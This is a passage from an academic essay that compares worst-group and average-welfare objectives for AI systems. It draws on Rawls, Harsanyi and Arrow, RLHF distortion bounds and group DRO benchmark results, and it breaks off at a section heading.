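Hertweck and colleagues' own example also supports using group averages. Six people earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. In one arrangement, members of groups A and B alternate up the scale. In the other, the three lowest-paid people all belong to group B, which is marginalised. Maximin and leximin, applied to individuals, rank the arrangements equally because the wages are the same. Hertweck and colleagues think that someone who cares about the worst off should prefer the first. The worst-group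 objective ranks it higher because its lower group mean is €30 rather than €20. Group averages therefore reflect disadvantage concentrated in a named group, but not disadvantage that is scattered or that affects a group nobody has named.

### Intersections and overlapping groups

Disadvantage can also be concentrated where two groups overlap. Suppose a system serves equal numbers of older and younger people, and half of each group use a phone and half use a computer. Older phone users and younger computer users get 0.50, and the other two combinations get 0.90. Older people, younger people, phone users and computer users all average 0.70, so a developer who checks one attribute at a time finds no gap.

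Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because n yes-or-no attributes produce 2ⁿ combinations. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before including age. As *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out, most of these groups will have very little data. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that there is no clear point to stop combining attributes, and no adequate moral reason to stop at single ones.

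One way to avoid this growth in the number of groups is to let them overlap, so that an older phone user counts as both an older user and a phone user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that can respond to a user's group memberships, and they compare each group's welfare with what its own best fixed policy would give it. Learning a separate policy for every combination of K groups could mean up to 2ᴷ learning problems, each with a fraction of the data. With their method, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. Adding groups therefore requires few extra comparisons unless one of them is very small. The guarantee covers only the averages of the groups that the developer has named, so a combination of groups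 has no protection unless the developer lists it as a group too.

### Who decides which groups count?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why people in Rawls's original position would choose a principle about groups at all, since each of them is an individual who might turn out to be the worst off. He accepted that a principle about individuals would make the judgement of a whole society depend on "how the unhappiest depressive fares". But he thought switching to groups to avoid this was ad hoc, and asked why depressives, alcoholics and paraplegics should not count as groups.

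In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives a partial answer to which groups should count. Because a society's basic structure affects people's prospects from birth, he counts "starting places" and not roles that people take on voluntarily. Each person normally has two such positions, one as an equal citizen and one defined by income and wealth. Sex, race and culture also count when people's basic rights depend on them. Rawls wanted few positions because he feared that many competing claims would create chaos. For example, workers in one industry may lose from free trade, but he held that their complaint should give way if free trade is better for equal citizens or for the least advantaged.

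Even so, he admitted "a certain arbitrariness" in identifying the least advantaged. He suggested counting either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. These definitions can include quite different numbers of people, and he justified accepting one on grounds of practical convenience.

A developer can use the idea of a starting place to choose groups. By that standard, people who cannot read the city's main language have a stronger claim to be a group than people who have not updated the app. But unlike Rawls's people behind the veil, the developer has an interest in the result. Splitting a group can lower the worst-group score but never raise it, so a developer judged by that score has a reason not to look for new groups. Someone other than the developer should therefore have a say in the list, and it should be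 settled before anyone compares policies.

### When groups are too small

Naming more groups eventually makes the lowest score mostly a matter of chance. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly for everyone, and a developer tests it on 100 groups with 25 questions each. The lowest-scoring group will typically get a little under 60% right, even though the system is equally accurate for every group. With only one question per group, each group's score is either 0% or 100%.

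Himmelreich and colleagues suggest two tests that account for this uncertainty. A group's measured accuracy m on n questions has a standard error of √(m(1 − m)/n). An optimist rejects the system only if m plus 1.64 standard errors is below the required accuracy for at least one group, while a pessimist accepts it only if m minus 1.64 standard errors is above the required accuracy for every group.

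For a group with 15 correct answers out of 25, this range runs from 44% to 76%, so at a standard of 70% the group would pass the optimist's test and fail the pessimist's. With 600 correct out of 1,000, it would fail both. The pessimist's test gives developers a reason to collect more data about small groups, since even a measured accuracy of 80% on 25 questions would fail. Himmelreich and colleagues leave out the correction for testing many groups at once. Here the developer has picked out the lowest of a hundred scores, so even the upper end of the range, 76%, is below the system's true accuracy of 80%.

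Michael Kearns and colleagues earlier proposed dealing with noise by multiplying each group's gap from the average by the group's share of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If the largest permitted result is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, however badly the system performs for it. Collecting more data from a group can also turn a pass into a fail. If average accuracy is 85% and a group's accuracy is 15%, the group passes when it is 1% of the data (0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007) but fails when it is 20% (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14).

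Noise can also change which group appears to be worst. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) evaluates classifiers on four groups. When each group had its own threshold, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if the four were tied. It would therefore be a mistake to redesign a system around whichever group came last in one evaluation. The groups' scores may be close because the system serves them about equally well.

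#### One person near zero

Even without measurement error, a group of one gives a single person enormous influence. Jacobsen and Kohli design aid programmes that satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect an algorithm's output. They chose to maximise total welfare partly because one person with a welfare of 0 brings the egalitarian objective to 0, regardless of everyone else's welfare.

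Averaging within groups reduces this sensitivity. If utilities run from 0 to 1, changing one person's utility moves the mean of a group of n people by at most 1/n. The worst-group score therefore moves by at most 1 divided by the size of the smallest group, which is at most 0.001 if every group has at least 1,000 members.

Giving each member less influence is also how large groups come to hide people who are badly served.

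### Doing without group labels

Developers can avoid naming groups by choosing a fraction α and maximising the average utility of the worst-served α of cases, whoever they involve. Setting α to 1 gives average welfare, and shrinking it to a single case gives maximin over cases. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) equates this quantity, known in finance as conditional value at risk, with the performance of the worst subpopulation of size α.

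The worst-fraction score is the mean of the lowest-scoring fraction α of cases. Any group that makes up at least α of the cases must have a mean at least that high, because no set of cases that large can have a lower one. Raising the score therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for every such group, including intersections of groups and groups that nobody has thought of. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) states the same result in terms of losses, the penalties for wrong predictions that most training methods minimise.

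The developer still has to choose α, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of groups. If everyone in each row of the screen-reader example gets the same utility in every case, and each person accounts for the same number of cases, the worst-off 5% average 0.60 under A and 0.40 under B. The worst-off 20% average 0.60 under A and 0.70 under B. B scores higher on the objective when α is between 10% and about 54%, and A scores higher otherwise.

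An objective that targets the worst 10% of cases may not protect a disadvantaged group, because bad cases can come from any group. Suppose one question in ten is about inheritance law, which the assistant handles badly for everyone. The worst 10% of cases will then be inheritance questions from all kinds of users, and the objective will reward improving those answers even if one group gets slightly worse answers on everything else. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses a related method that limits the worst group's loss without knowing the groups. Its limit is least accurate when the smallest group is small and another group does well on average but has a few very bad cases.

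Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Waterbirds, a standard set of test images, mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. A water bird on land then produces a high loss, and giving such images more weight helps correct the mistake. But *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that mislabelled images also produce high losses. If 1% of labels are wrong and all of them fall in the worst 5% of cases, a fifth of the cases that training focuses on are mislabelled. *DORO* (2021) reports that outliers harm worst-case training more than ordinary training.

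Discarding the most extreme cases to solve this problem may exclude some of the people the system serves worst. Jo and colleagues instead give more weight to training examples that resemble a reference set built from a small sample with correct labels and known groups. Their method requires group labels, but far fewer than group DRO, which trains directly on the worst group's loss. They also found that an earlier method for handling wrong labels did much worse when the errors were concentrated in minority groups.

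*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) offers a compromise. The developer chooses some core attributes, such as age and language, and the method finds the subpopulation of a given size, defined by those attributes, on which the model performs worst. This covers intersections without listing them. It also averages over everything else, so an isolated hard question or wrong label has less effect. The developer still has to decide which attributes matter, and including the topic of the question would bring back the inheritance problem.

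### What the groups must be like

The worst-group objective tracks the worst-off people only if the members of each group are served about equally well. If nobody is more than d below their own group's mean, then nobody is more than d below the worst group's mean. So when d is small, the worst group's mean will be low if anyone is served very badly.

To match Rawls's concern, the groups must also reflect positions that people did not choose, and the developer must rank them by primary goods. Wealthy foreign executives might be the assistant's worst-served users if they cannot read the city's main language, but they would not be among the least advantaged.

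How well the worst-group objective tracks average welfare depends instead on differences between groups. If every group's mean under the average-best policy is close to the overall average, the earlier check shows that switching to the worst-group choice lowers average welfare only slightly. Districts with identical mixes of users meet this condition perfectly, but measuring them separately gives the city no information beyond the average. Groups that differ more can still be safe if the worst-off group is large enough, and gains enough, to offset most of the others' losses. The groups must also be large enough for the city to measure their means reliably.

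These requirements conflict, because more uniform groups are usually smaller, with means that are further apart and harder to estimate. Variation can be small both within and between groups only if the system already serves everyone about equally well.

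## Does a worst-group objective need less knowledge of people's utilities?

Finding the worst-off group requires comparing the welfare of different people, however a developer draws the groups. Arrow and Harsanyi both thought that maximin required less interpersonal comparison than utilitarianism does.

Arrow started from economists' use of utility to explain people's choices. Any numbers that put the options in a person's order of preference explain that person's choices equally well, so choices don't show how much utility someone has or whether it is more than someone else's. He concluded that adding up utilities was "indefensible as it stands". Maximin also compares people, but Arrow pointed out that it needs only "interpersonal ordinality", a ranking of who is worse off than whom. A utilitarian must know whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

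Harsanyi agreed that Rawls's principle depended much less than utilitarianism on comparing utilities, but he doubted that this was a merit. He thought utilitarians are often uncertain because moral problems are hard, and that a rigid rule avoids this uncertainty only by getting many important cases wrong. But in his postscript, he called the reduced dependence on comparing utilities "an important advantage" when economists use maximin as an approximation.

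### Levels and units

Comparing levels means asking whether one person is better off than another, while comparing units means asking whether one person gains more from a change than another loses. A teacher may know that an extra lesson would help one pupil twice as much as another without knowing which pupil is happier.

Maximin over individuals gives the same answer if we apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility, because the worst-off person is still the worst off. Average welfare may give a different answer. In the mild city case, replacing every utility u with −1/u² changes the policy with the highest average from A to B. But average welfare gives the same answer if we add a different constant to each person's utilities, because every policy's average then changes by the same amount. This can change maximin's answer, since the constants can change who is worst off.

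This much supports Arrow and Harsanyi, but averaging within groups removes the advantage. Suppose both members of one group have a utility of 0.50, while the members of another have utilities of 0.10 and 1.00. The first group has the lower mean, 0.50 compared with 0.55. Taking the square root of every utility keeps the four people in the same order but changes the means to 0.71 and 0.66, so the second group is now worse off. Knowing how individuals rank is therefore not enough to identify the worst-off group. A worst-group objective needs comparable units as well as comparable levels, while average welfare needs only comparable units.

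Harsanyi's income tax example avoids the problem, because in a model like Stern's the government can maximise the grant to the least productive person without measuring anyone's utility. The city cannot avoid measuring utility in this way if it knows only which answers its assistant's users prefer.

### What choices between answers leave out

In the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences between rewards, so the fitted rewards are unique only up to an added constant, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). If a developer fits a separate reward for each group, each group has its own unknown constant. The constant can also differ between prompts, because people compare answers to the same prompt and their choices do not link the rewards for one prompt to those for another. A reward model still produces definite numbers, but their level depends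 on details of training, such as the model's starting point, rather than on people's choices.

Average welfare is unaffected, but the worst-group objective is not. Suppose two groups of equal size must share either answer X or answer Y. Each cell gives the figure for X and then for Y:

| Scores | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Lowest | Sum picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 2, 1.5 | 0, 0.5 | X | Y |
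| Add 3 to group 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 3.5 | 5, 4.5 | 2, 1 | X | X |
| Multiply group 2 by 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 1.5 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 1 | Y | Y |

The first two rows predict the same choices, with 73% of group 1 preferring X and 62% of group 2 preferring Y. But maximin picks Y in the first row and X in the second, switching once the added constant exceeds 1. The developer could not learn which row is right by collecting more comparisons.

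Multiplying group 2's scores by 3 changes which option has the highest sum, but it also changes the predicted comparisons, because 82% of group 2 would now prefer Y. Comparisons can therefore distinguish the first row from the third, provided that both groups choose equally consistently. Gölz and colleagues call this consistency β and assume that it is the same for everyone. If one group chooses less consistently, the fitted rewards make it look as if that group cares less. For example, suppose two groups value one answer 0.5 more than another, but β is 4 for the first group and 2 for the second. The first group will choose the better answer 88% of the time and the second 73%, so the fitted difference will be twice as large for the first.

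Maximin also depends on this assumption about units. The table does not show this because Group 2 gets 0 from X, which stays 0 whatever number the developer multiplies the group's scores by. If Group 2's original scores had been 0.9 for X and 1.4 for Y, multiplying them by 3 would have switched maximin's choice from Y to X.

Milder forms of priority for the worse off are also sensitive to a constant added to everyone's utility. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) presents a method for deciding whose preferences to collect next that can give extra weight to people with low estimated utility. The method adds the constant to keep its formula well defined, but the paper treats it as part of the objective because it changes people's relative priority. The paper's tests use constants from 0.1 to 1 with an exponent of −5, which is strongly egalitarian. With the usual formula for such objectives,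 a small gain in utility for someone at 0.2 then counts 729 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.8 when the constant is 0.1, but only about 11 times as much when it is 1. The constant has no effect if the objective is a plain sum.

### Can richer questions help?

Halpern and colleagues illustrate a related problem with two answers. One gives everyone a utility of 2, while the other gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first answer scores higher on Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, which is their example of an egalitarian objective. It also scores higher on maximin. If each person makes one comparison, each answer wins half the time, as it would if everybody were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues cite two studies showing that one comparison per person cannot reveal which answer a more egalitarian objective should rank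 higher.

A second comparison from each person would help distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one. If everyone answers the same question twice, independently, indifferent people give the same answer 50% of the time. In the divided population, each person has a 73% chance of choosing their favourite, so 61% give the same answer twice. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can do the same under other conditions, and the time people take to choose may show how strongly they feel.

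None of these methods reveals utility levels without a further assumption. Suppose the half of the population that likes the first answer better gets 12 from it and 11 from the second, instead of 2 and 1. Every difference in utility stays the same, so people would make the same choices however many questions the developer asked. But the lowest utility is now 2 under the first answer and 3 under the second, so maximin selects the second. The studies of two comparisons avoid this problem by assuming that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's measured features. This rules out a separate constant for each person, so the model sets the levels by assumption.

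### How much average welfare can comparisons lose?

Maximising average welfare requires knowing differences in utility but not levels, and a developer can still fail to do it. The fitted rewards give these differences if everyone in a group has the same preferences, the developer knows who belongs to which group, and β is the same for everyone. If the developer pools comparisons from people with different preferences, much of this information is lost.

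Gölz and colleagues give an example with many possible answers, one of which is special. A small minority values the special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at a small amount. Suppose this amount is 0.05, β is 5 and the minority makes up 11.2% of the population. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, while the majority chooses another answer over it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every answer beats every other half the time. A developer who sees only these choices cannot tell which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.112 and that of each other answer is 0.044.

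Distortion measures this kind of loss. It is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the developer reaches from comparisons alone, in the worst case over everything people's utilities might be. When each person makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

if the number of possible answers is large. With β = 1, this is 1.08, so a developer can hope to guarantee about 92% of the best average welfare. With β = 5, it is 2.53, or about 39%. The bound assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot improve it.

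The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. With utilities between 0 and 1, someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the best 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. At β = 5, someone who cares moderately chooses almost as reliably as someone who cares a great deal.

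#### A method that reaches the bound

Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy. The proof is short. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where two utilities are equal. Call its slope there L, which is 1/4 before multiplying by β, and call its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1 ℓ. For any answers x and y, Gölz and colleagues show that:

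P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (L × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y)

Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average welfare. The left side is at least zero, because people prefer the Nash policy's answers at least half the time. The highest average welfare is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's, and L/ℓ equals the bound above.

Ordinary RLHF can do much worse. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the policy close to a reference model. A single reward cannot fit conflicting preferences on every pair of answers, so it fits best on the pairs people compare most often. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never gives. The policy cannot move far enough from the reference model to give that answer, which leaves two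 others. The reward ranks those two in the wrong order because people rarely compared them directly.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model gives. They study a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards and find that, in a representative range of settings, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B limits how far the two distributions of answers differ on a logarithmic scale. If the distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to β. Brodkey and colleagues explain that distortion under Nash learning grows at the same rate, though not necessarily with the same constant factor, and that the RLHF result assumes unlimited comparisons. In a plain-language summary, Oko and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences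 do not usually make RLHF break down, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare answers that the reference model produced.

#### Guarantees for each group

Brodkey and colleagues extend the bound to every named group when the system can respond to users' group memberships. With enough data and β at 5, each group gets at least 1/2.53, or about 39%, of the utility its own best fixed policy would give it. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the system is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The general guarantee also covers the worst-off group. Because no single policy can give a group more than its own best policy does, the lowest group utility is at least 39% of the highest minimum that any single policy could achieve.

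These guarantees rest on an assumption about utility levels, because Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues both place everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and ratios depend on where zero is. In the example with the special answer, adding 1 to every utility would reduce the ratio of the two averages from 2.52 to 1.06 but leave the difference between them at 0.068.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

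The missing levels may still be facts about people. Harsanyi argued that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so a person with someone else's biology and life history would have that person's utilities. Comparing two people then means asking how well off one would be in the other's place, with the other's tastes. He admitted that such judgements are often wrong, but noted that everyone makes them, for example when deciding which friend most needs their time. If he is right, a developer needs evidence about people's welfare from outside the comparisons, or must use a convention instead.

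One convention is to measure each group's gain or loss from a common baseline, such as the policy already in use. This removes the unknown constants, but it treats everyone as equally well off under the baseline, so a group that the current system serves badly gets no priority. Keeping the current policy gives every group a score of 0, and any change that harms a group gives that group a negative score, so the worst-group objective never makes any group worse off than it is now. The city will therefore keep whichever of A and B it already uses.

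Another approach is to minimise the largest shortfall between what a group gets and what it would get under its own best policy. This compares people's complaints much as contractualists do, and it requires units of utility, but not levels, to be comparable across groups. It rests on the value judgement that nobody has a complaint once they get their favourite available policy, even if that policy serves them very badly.

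A developer could also rescale each group's utilities so that the worst policy for that group scores 0 and the best scores 1. This sets the units as well as the levels, by assuming that every group has the same amount at stake. In the severe case, it gives the minority's 0.02 the same importance as the majority's 0.78. A similar proposal treats everyone's highest possible utility as equal, and everyone's lowest as equal. Harsanyi reports that Rawls criticised this proposal, and agrees that using it in moral philosophy would require arbitrary and implausible assumptions.

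The last option in the table below is to treat people's direct ratings as utilities, as Brodkey and colleagues did with the published results of a coffee taste test. Ratings provide both levels and units if the same rating means the same welfare for everyone. But suppose fluent readers rate every answer 0.25 too low. In the mild case, the worst group's rating would then be 0.60 under A and 0.57 under B, so the worst-group objective would switch from B to A. Average welfare would favour A with or without the error.

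The table shows what the worst-group objective selects in the city's two cases if the assistant can randomise, A or C is already in use, and the ratings are accurate:

| Method | Value judgement | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the current policy | Everyone is equally well off now | A | C |
| Shortfall from own best policy | Nobody with their favourite policy has a complaint | 29% A, 71% B | 97.5% C, 2.5% D |
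| Own worst = 0, own best = 1 | Every group has equally much at stake | Half A, half B | Half C, half D |
| Direct ratings | Equal ratings mean equal welfare | B | D |

In the severe case, average welfare is 0.74 with the first method, 0.72 with the second, 0.43 with the third and 0.12 with the fourth. So the choice of scale can matter as much as the choice between average welfare and a worst-group objective.

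#### Measuring the same thing for everyone

The city could avoid measuring utilities by counting something concrete, such as how often users find the right form. Arrow's objections to Rawls's use of primary goods apply to this approach too. If income is the measure, a person with haemophilia who needs $4,000 of treatment a year counts as no worse off than a healthy person with the same income. Including health would help, but someone would then have to decide how to weigh health against money, which Arrow thought was in principle as hard as comparing utilities. He added that a single measure good enough for maximin would also solve most of the problem for utilitarians, although they would still need comparable units.

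*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable when a common unit can express them all. Money does not automatically provide such a unit. In one of the paper's examples, adding up households' welfare in money, at the same reference prices for everyone, leads to a different policy than adding up comparable utilities. The paper traces such disagreements to the unit implicit in each method.

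#### How much error can each choice survive?

The city does not need to know the exact levels or units if its choice would be the same over the whole range it considers plausible. In the mild case, B is the worst-group choice unless the city has overestimated the majority's utilities by more than 0.22 relative to the minority's. A has the higher average welfare unless each unit of the minority's utility is worth more than 1.6 times what the city assumed.

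In the severe case, if the city has overestimated the majority's utilities by just over 0.02, the correct worst-group choice changes from D to C. Average welfare favours C unless the city has undervalued the minority's units by a factor of more than 156. The worst-group objective therefore loses most of the assistant's value because of a difference in levels that the city is very unlikely to be able to measure.

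## What does worst-group training do to accuracy for each group and on average?

Comparing how well a system serves different groups is easier when it sorts images, predicts illness or ranks search results, because developers can score it the same way for everyone. If a classifier is right about 90% of one group's cases and 60% of another's, it serves the second group worse. Accuracy differs from utility, since a wrong answer may harm one person far more than another, but measuring it shows how much worst-group training improves results for one group and worsens them for the rest.

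### How group DRO works

Standard training minimises the average loss over all training examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a version that many later studies use as a point of comparison. The developer labels each training example with its group, gives every group a weight, and repeats four steps:

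- Take an example, or in practice a small batch, and measure the model's loss on it.
- Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
- Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
- Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. If the losses stayed the same for 20 such rounds, the weights would be 0.83 and 0.17, and training would focus mostly on the first group. Once that group's loss fell below the other's, the weights would start to shift back toward the second group. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which put all the weight on the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings.

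Training changes the weights to search for the supporting weights described earlier. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the losses are convex in the model's parameters, a condition that neural networks do not meet. In a counterexample with two data points, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed set of weights produces a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

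### When a model can fit every example

A large neural network can often get every training example right. Its training loss is then close to zero for every group, so it satisfies both the average and worst-group objectives, and changing the group weights makes little difference.

The CelebA task is to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. A network can do well on the training photographs by associating blond hair with women and memorising the exceptions, which doesn't help it with blond men it has never seen. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training and group DRO both gave almost perfect accuracy on the training photographs. On new photographs, both gave about 95% accuracy overall and 41% for the worst group.

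Regularisation makes the choice of objective matter. It limits how closely a model fits its training data, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early, so the model gets some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which. With a strong penalty, standard training reached 40% accuracy on the worst group's training photographs, while group DRO reached 93%. On new photographs from that group, standard training reached 38% and group DRO 87%.

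Models overfit small groups more than large ones. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy under group DRO was 15.4 points lower on new examples than on training examples for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. To give small groups more weight in training, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. This raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

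The table gives the results for each method after separate tuning. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" appear mostly in contradictions, so they can mislead the model when they appear in other pairs.

| Test | Average, standard | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard | Worst group, group DRO |
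|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5. The worst groups are tiny, so even large gains for them add few correct answers. If blond men are the worst-served group in CelebA under standard training, and new photographs have the same mix as the training set, eight or nine of every 1,000 photographs show blond men. Group DRO gets at least 3.5 more of those right but 20 fewer right overall, so it gets at least 23.5 fewer of the others right. The change is an improvement only if a correct answer about a blond man counts roughly six times as much as one about anyone else. That weight is well above the threshold of 1.6 in the city's mild case and far below the threshold of 156 in the severe one.

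These groups also differ from the ones a welfare objective would normally use, because they depend on the correct label as well as the person. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so a classifier could get half of them wrong and still classify 99% of men correctly. A developer who used men and women as the groups might not notice these errors. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups that would expose a known shortcut, and group DRO is good at removing such shortcuts.

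### Does simple balancing do as well?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with much simpler methods. One is to discard training examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, then train as usual. In CelebA, this leaves 5,548 photographs, about 3% of the original set. They also added a fourth test, CivilComments, in which the model judges whether online comments are toxic. The table gives the worst group's accuracy:

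| Test | Standard | Balanced by discarding | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the misleading words appear in only about 7% of the examples, by their counts, so balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a minor shortcut.

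Standard training also did far better here than in the earlier experiments, reaching 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA instead of 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, such as learning rate, for each method and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four tests fell by about 15 points for both standard training and group DRO. Switching from standard training to group DRO had raised worst-group accuracy by only 7 points. A developer may therefore help the worst group more by measuring every group before choosing a model than by changing the training objective. Idrissi and colleagues reported only worst-group accuracy, so their results do not show how much average accuracy fell.

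More recent methods still depend on this kind of selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other tests, but it uses group labels to choose the final version of every method, even those that train without them. Gains over group DRO can be small. Across five tabular datasets in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% for group DRO and 73.7% for the new method when both had the true group labels.

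Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes each group's members stay much the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of species within a minority group in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most methods. After a similar change to CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% for a method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original photographs.

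When conditions change, the same method can also improve both average and worst-group accuracy. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that standard training had moderate average accuracy in its tests but almost zero worst-group accuracy. Group DRO partly corrected this. In one test on Adult, a census dataset, the paper's new method had the highest average accuracy (71.5%) and the highest worst-group accuracy (61.3%).

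### When one group is harder to predict

Group DRO treats a group with high loss the same way whether the model was fitted mainly to other groups or no model could predict this group's outcomes well from the available data.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which a model must predict a single number for two groups, and its loss is the squared error. The true value is always 0.1 in the steady group. In the noisy group, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the ideal prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss it could get from either prediction.

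| Prediction | Steady group's loss | Noisy group's loss | Steady group's excess loss | Noisy group's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO selects 0.6 because this lowers the noisy group's loss from 0.29 to 0.26, even though it raises the steady group's loss by 0.21. Minimising the largest excess loss gives 0.3 instead. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) warns of the same danger when researchers combine data from several sites to estimate treatment effects, because a few noisy sites can dominate the result.

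Excess loss measures how far a group falls short of its own best policy, so it rests on the earlier value judgement that a group with the best available predictions has no complaint. Minimizing the largest excess loss can also lead to bad choices. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, with a small constant set to 0.01, model X gives two groups losses of 0.50 and 0.90, and model Y gives them 0.51 and 0.40. A third model gives them 0 and 1. The first group's excess loss is therefore 0.50 under X and 0.51 under Y, and the second group's is no larger under either model. The rule picks X, whereas group DRO picks Y, which raises the first group's loss by only 0.01 and lowers the second's by 0.50.

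The developer also has to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, do this for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. They train models on each group separately, measure the loss on held-out patients, and subtract a margin for uncertainty. With data from a US health survey, they used different information for each of three groups, which spread the achievable losses further apart than in the original data. Their method had a worst-group excess loss of 0.278, compared with 0.299 for the next best method. Their method also changes how groups share a model, so the objective may explain only part of the gain.

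The method did worse than the alternatives in a similar test on four small heart hospitals. For a hospital with 123 patients, the margin for uncertainty lowered the estimated achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. This made the hospital appear to have far more room for improvement than it probably did, so training gave it too much weight.

### Patients and levelling down

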